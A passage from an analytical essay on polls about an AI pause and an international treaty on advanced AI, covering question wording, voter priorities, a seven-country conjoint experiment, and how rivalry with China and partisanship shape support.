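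The arguments made little difference. Support varied by no more than 4 points across the three versions of YouGov's second poll, and chance could explain that because only about 330 people answered each one. In AIMS, two thirds of the people shown the version with the critics' view backed the pause.

The difference between YouGov's first poll (69%) and its second (61%) was larger, at 8 points, even though both used the same wording. YouGov ran the first poll soon after the letter was in the news, and asked about the pause just after asking whether AI would overtake human intelligence. In the second, the pause question followed a series of questions about human extinction, which one might have expected to raise support, so timing may well have mattered more than wording.

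Rethink Priorities found the lowest support and suggests that its more neutral wording may be the reason. It also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, but that can't fully explain the lower support because opposition was also higher than in YouGov's polls. A separate YouGov poll for AIPI, listed by AI Impacts, asked about a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and found 49% in favour and 25% against. Support may have been lower because the question mentioned legal force, which any binding treaty would also have.

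These results count against the simplest version of the sceptical case, that people just follow whatever arguments the pollster gives them. Changing the arguments moved support for the pause by a few points, compared with 42 points for AIPI's ban when the alternative changed.

### Pseudo-opinions

Rethink Priorities also worried that some of the answers might be "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot when surveyed about something they have never considered. The same person might give a different answer a week later. The pause was a likely subject for pseudo-opinions because it was complicated and new to most respondents. Rethink Priorities began a separate project to learn how people were thinking about its questions.

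People who expected more harm from AI, worried about it more or thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more inclined to support the pause. Pseudo-opinions should have had little to do with people's other beliefs, so many of the answers presumably reflected a real attitude. It is less clear whether that attitude was about the pause itself. Someone who is uneasy about AI may say yes to any proposal that restrains it, which is what the sceptics think is happening.

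Pseudo-opinions could be a bigger problem in polls on a treaty than in polls on a pause. Most people can imagine companies stopping work for six months. To have a view on a treaty, they need some idea of who would sign it, what it would forbid and what would happen to a country that cheated. A one-line question leaves them to fill in all of this.

### How much AI matters to voters

People can hold a real opinion without caring much about it. In the same 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who picked nuclear war. Rethink Priorities expected the public to welcome well-designed regulation but saw "little mass appeal" for more extreme positions.

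Americans have since grown angrier about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 30% described themselves as angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024, and half described themselves as worried. Even so, few voters consider AI a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an American magazine, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2% did both (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

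The title of Jain's piece overstates this. A voter who puts prices and health care ahead of AI may still care about AI, and people reasonably give priority to problems that politicians seem able to solve. But the figures do affect how far campaigners can claim a mandate, because a politician who ignores a 70% majority runs little risk if hardly anyone in it will base their vote on the issue. Voters also have no obvious party to turn to. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI in autumn 2026, but few thought either party had an advantage on the subject.

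This could change quickly. In AIPI's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, although respondents may expect others to care more without planning to change their own votes.

### How campaigners can reply

The case that support depends on wording is weaker for regulation than for a ban. AIPI asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and a majority supported it each time. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing by government experts to 78% for standards when the alternative was no regulation. Rutgers, which has no campaign to promote, similarly found that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. If people had no real view, their answers would not favour regulation so consistently.

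These results show less about public opinion on a treaty, because all eight of AIPI's questions were about what the American government should do, and none offered anything stricter than oversight.

Campaigners could more convincingly reply that a ban doesn't need to be everyone's first choice. At least 44% of the voters who preferred standards to a ban also preferred a ban to no regulation. If governments fail to pass binding standards, the realistic choice is between a ban and no regulation, and a large majority prefers the ban. If mandatory standards are expected, the 21% figure is the better guide.

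The preference for standards over a ban also counts only against a treaty that would impose a ban. States could instead use a treaty to apply mandatory standards across borders, as they would with the inspection agency that the University of Maryland's respondents favoured.

### What a fair treaty question would offer

Most of the polls that campaigners cite ask about one proposal by itself. Data for Progress seems to have done so with the Sanders–Casar bill. To find out whether people want a treaty, as opposed to anything that restrains AI, a pollster would have to set it against the main alternatives:

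- leaving the present rules as they are
- binding American standards, whatever other countries do
- an agreement with other countries, including China, on shared standards and inspections
- a treaty with the same countries that bans superintelligence until an agreed body is satisfied that it is safe

Four options make six pairings, few enough for an online survey. Alternatively, respondents could rank all four. Each description should be about as long as the others and include a drawback, such as foreign inspectors in American data centres or the loss of useful AI systems. None should promise success. If the standards are described as ones that "prevent AI from evading human control", the treaty should be described just as generously, but it would be better to tell respondents that experts disagree about whether either would work.

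The pollster should also vary the order of the options, let people say they are unsure and ask how much the issue matters to their vote. Showing a random half of the sample the arguments for and against would test whether those arguments change people's answers. If respondents preferred the treaty to American standards in such a survey, campaigners would have much better grounds for claiming a mandate. If they preferred it only to the present rules, the treaty would be in the same position as AIPI's ban.

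## Support by country and party, and the effect of rivalry with China

A treaty to limit advanced AI would achieve little without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. The best evidence on opinion in both countries comes from a single experiment, which suggests that people in these two countries are less keen on international rules than people elsewhere.

### An experiment in seven countries

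For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals with randomly varied features, which shows how much each feature matters. The 14,239 respondents lived in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare, and picked one from each pair. Every proposal had three features:

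- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would be either national or "agreed internationally by many countries".

Lundgren and Tallberg report the results as marginal means. The marginal mean of a feature is the share of times people chose a proposal that had it, averaged over the other features. A marginal mean of 50% indicates that the feature made no difference on average. Safety proposals had a marginal mean of about 56% and innovation proposals about 44%. International proposals had about 51.5% and national proposals about 48.5%, a gap roughly a quarter as large.

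The preferences behind these gaps are somewhat stronger than they look. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice between them could not reveal a preference for safety or innovation. Leaving those pairs out, a safety proposal beat an innovation proposal about 61% of the time:

(0.563 − 0.43 × 0.5) / 0.57 ≈ 0.61

The same calculation has international rules beating national ones about 53% of the time, which is still a slight preference.

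The table shows estimates for each country from the study's supplement, in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error for the international figure.

| Country | Safety over innovation | International over national | Margin (international) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 14.2 | 7.0 | ±3.1 |
| India | 3.0 | 5.4 | ±2.8 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 4.6 | ±1.6 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 4.2 | ±1.3 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 3.4 | ±2.9 |
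| United States | 16.8 | 0.4 | ±1.3 |
| China | 1.3 | −4.0 | ±1.3 |

The gap between American support for international rules and for national rules is close to zero. With a margin of error of ±1.3 points, the true gap is unlikely to exceed 2 points in either direction. Americans cared a good deal about safety but, on average, hardly at all about whether the rules were international. Chinese respondents clearly preferred national rules, but their preference for safety was small enough to be due to chance.

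The Chinese preference for national rules is also fairly weak. Chinese respondents favoured government over technology firms by 10 points, more than twice their preference for national over international rules. If the estimates are added together, a proposal for safety rules set internationally by governments should win about 54% of its comparisons in China, against 58% for the national version. In the United States, both versions should win about 60%. Because a treaty is an agreement between governments, it would have the feature that mattered most to Chinese respondents, which was that government rather than technology firms set the rules.

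None of the proposals would have limited frontier AI. Of the three areas, warfare is probably the closest to what a treaty on advanced AI would cover. It also had the strongest overall preference for international rules, at 5 points compared with about 2 for the workplace and policing. But Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for warfare, and Americans again had no clear preference. Respondents also had to guess which countries would agree to the rules. A Chinese respondent might reasonably reject rules written by the United States but welcome rules that restrained it.

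### How far polls can measure opinion in China

The 2,036 Chinese respondents came from the online panels of Dynata, a survey company, and were much better educated than the population. Of them, 46% had a bachelor's degree or expected to get one, while only about 15% of China's population had any college education in the 2020 census. Weighting cannot have fully corrected this difference. The smallest weight was 0.75, so people who had or expected a degree still made up at least 34% of the weighted sample.

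This may not have distorted the result much. Across the seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg compared well-educated, well-paid professionals and managers with people who were none of these things, and found no significant difference in their preference for international rules. That comparison does not show whether the same is true within China.

The Chinese respondents did at least pass an attention check more often than the Americans. Lundgren and Tallberg included a question whose text told people to ignore it and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". In China 69% did so, compared with 57% in the United States.

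Chinese respondents also rated every proposal more highly than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to a different way of using rating scales. Asking people to choose between two proposals avoids this problem. But if polls simply asked whether people support a treaty, and found 80% support in China and 60% in Britain, the two figures would be hard to compare.

People in a one-party state may also avoid answers that could get them into trouble, and the experiment did not measure this. Choosing between whole proposals protects them somewhat, because one choice doesn't reveal their view of any single feature. If respondents were being cautious, that could help explain their strong preference for government authority. Caution is a less convincing explanation for their preference for national rules, because the Chinese government has publicly called for global governance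 of AI.

Other surveys add little. Focaldata's *Public support for principles of international cooperation across 34 countries* (2026) describes a survey of 35,339 people in countries including China, but its announcement does not mention AI. The experiment is decent evidence about educated Chinese internet users but weak evidence about the rest of the Chinese public. Public opinion may matter less to a treaty's chances in China than in the United States, because China's leaders do not face competitive elections.

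### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries, not including China. In the first half of 2025, Pew asked people whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China.

This is a problem for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in which the United States and China would lead the coalition. People in many countries might prefer a different leader. The EU did reasonably well even in non-member countries, with a median of 48%. That suggests people can accept a foreign regulator, although Pew did not ask whether they would give one power over their own country's AI companies.

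Trust in one's own government does not seem to rule out support for international rules. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted India to regulate AI, the highest figure reported for any country, yet Indians clearly preferred international rules in the conjoint experiment. Among Americans, 44% trusted the US to regulate AI and 47% did not. Republicans were more trusting than Democrats (54% to 36%), perhaps because the president was a Republican.

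Americans are also among the most worried about AI. About half were more concerned than excited about its growing use, compared with a median of 34% across the 25 countries. A lack of concern about AI therefore doesn't explain any lukewarm support among Americans for international rules.

### American leadership and who should be in charge

Rivalry with China is a more likely reason. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 American adults to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% answered 6 or more, including 37% who answered 10. When rating their concern about China leading, 72% also answered 6 or more.

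RAND calls this "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public sees AI as a race the country must win. That is too strong, because a 6 is only one step above the middle of the scale and respondents didn't have to give up anything for American leadership. When Pew offered verbal categories a year later, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% of little or no importance (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). About 44% of RAND's respondents had chosen 9 or 10, so the two surveys may have found much the same opinion but used different cutoffs.

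Only 12% of Pew's respondents thought the United States was ahead of China in developing AI, while 36% thought China was ahead. Few respondents therefore shared the assumption behind a warning critics often make, that a moratorium would give away the American lead. Believing that China is ahead could reduce support for a treaty if people fear falling further behind, or increase it if they like the idea of an agreement that holds China back.

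RAND's survey also asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above" (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). Among people who picked a type of overseer, more than half chose either a multinational or a public-private partnership. The US government and private firms had moderate support.

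Sargent and colleagues count "none of the above" answers as no opinion, but some respondents may have distrusted everyone on the list. A public-private partnership could also be entirely American, so the combined figure does not show that most people wanted international control. The question was also about who should run advanced AI, so it is more relevant to the multinational consortium Miotti proposed than to a treaty that stops anyone from building it.

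The survey is more useful for showing what concern about China does to these choices. Sargent and colleagues estimated its effect while controlling for age, sex, income and views on monitoring and American leadership. Each extra point of concern, on the scale from 0 to 10, multiplied the odds of choosing a given overseer over "none of the above" by:

- e^0.135 ≈ 1.14 for the US government
- e^0.108 ≈ 1.11 for private firms
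- e^−0.046 ≈ 0.96 for a multinational partnership, a change small enough to be chance

The odds of choosing the US government were almost four times as high for a person with the maximum concern about China as for a person with none (e^1.35 ≈ 3.9). Concern about China is therefore associated with support for American control, but the survey does not clearly show that it reduces support for multinational control. People who thought it important to monitor AI leaned towards a multinational partnership more than any other option, and the odds of choosing one rose by about 23% with each point of importance.

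### Where the parties divide

A treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, which in practice requires votes from both parties. Partisan differences are therefore a bigger obstacle to a treaty than to an ordinary law. Majorities in both parties supported the international agency in the University of Maryland's survey, but the parties are further apart when pollsters ask about competition or acting alone.

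In Pew's June 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. AP-NORC found a similar pattern that autumn. Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but differed on competition with other countries. More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too quickly.

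Even so, competing with China was not among the public's top priorities. Slightly under half of adults called it extremely or very important, compared with about 8 in 10 for human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

The widest split over international cooperation was in the Fox News poll of May 2026, where 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Voters as a whole divided almost evenly. In June 2026, AIPI asked about shared safety standards without offering independent action as the alternative, and the party gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

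The Fox News result suggests that the American figure in the conjoint experiment may be near zero because Democrats' preference for international rules and Republicans' preference for national ones cancel out. This is only a guess, because Lundgren and Tallberg did not break down the American results by party. Left-right ideology also made little difference across the seven countries together.

In Pew's survey, 56% of Americans aged 65 and over considered leadership in AI highly important, compared with 26% of those under 30, a bigger gap than the one between the parties. Yet in the Fox News poll, voters over 65 favoured coordination by 54% to 45%, while voters under 30 were evenly divided. Older Americans evidently do not see leading in AI and coordinating with other countries as incompatible, and they may imagine the United States leading the coordination.

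### Caution when it costs the lead

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split, however, on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind. President Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead of other countries. Even people who take the danger seriously may therefore not accept a slowdown by their own country alone.

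TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans in a June 2024 AIPI poll preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The poll doesn't clearly show how rivalry with China affects support, because AIPI described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A voter who was worried about China could choose it for that reason, and the reported wording included no warning that China might get ahead.

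Other pollsters have attached that cost to caution:

| Poll | Cautious answer | Competitive answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, US, June 2024 | Keep dangerous tools from adversaries | Move as fast as possible to be first | 75% in each party chose caution |
| AIPI, US, June 2024 | Use the US lead to stop any country building powerful AI | Build quickly to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
| Napolitan, US, March 2026 | Light regulation is the bigger risk | Strict rules that might let China lead are the bigger risk | 43% to 33% |
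| Public First, UK, 2024 | Develop responsibly, even if countries like China lead | Stay at the technological frontier | 43% to 39% |

The advantage for caution shrinks as its drawbacks become more explicit. These polls come from different years and two countries, so other differences between them could explain part of this pattern, but the pattern fits the split in the Politico poll.

The plan in AIPI's second question is the closest to a treaty in its aim, which is to stop every country from building powerful AI. However, the United States would use its advantage to enforce the limits without other countries' agreement. Support for the plan may depend on believing that the United States has this advantage, and few Americans believed that by June 2026.

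The partisan divide does not always appear when China comes up. Napolitan News Service (2026), an American polling outlet, found that 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats considered light regulation the bigger risk, so Republicans were, if anything, more cautious. *What does the public think about AI? UK, 2024* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research firm Public First, found that the disagreement in Britain cut across parties. Perhaps Republicans respond more to the idea of American leadership than to the risk of Chinese leadership, but one poll is weak evidence for that.

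The questions that mentioned a downside to caution described one country holding back on AI while China continued, so the answers do not show how people would judge a treaty that also bound China.
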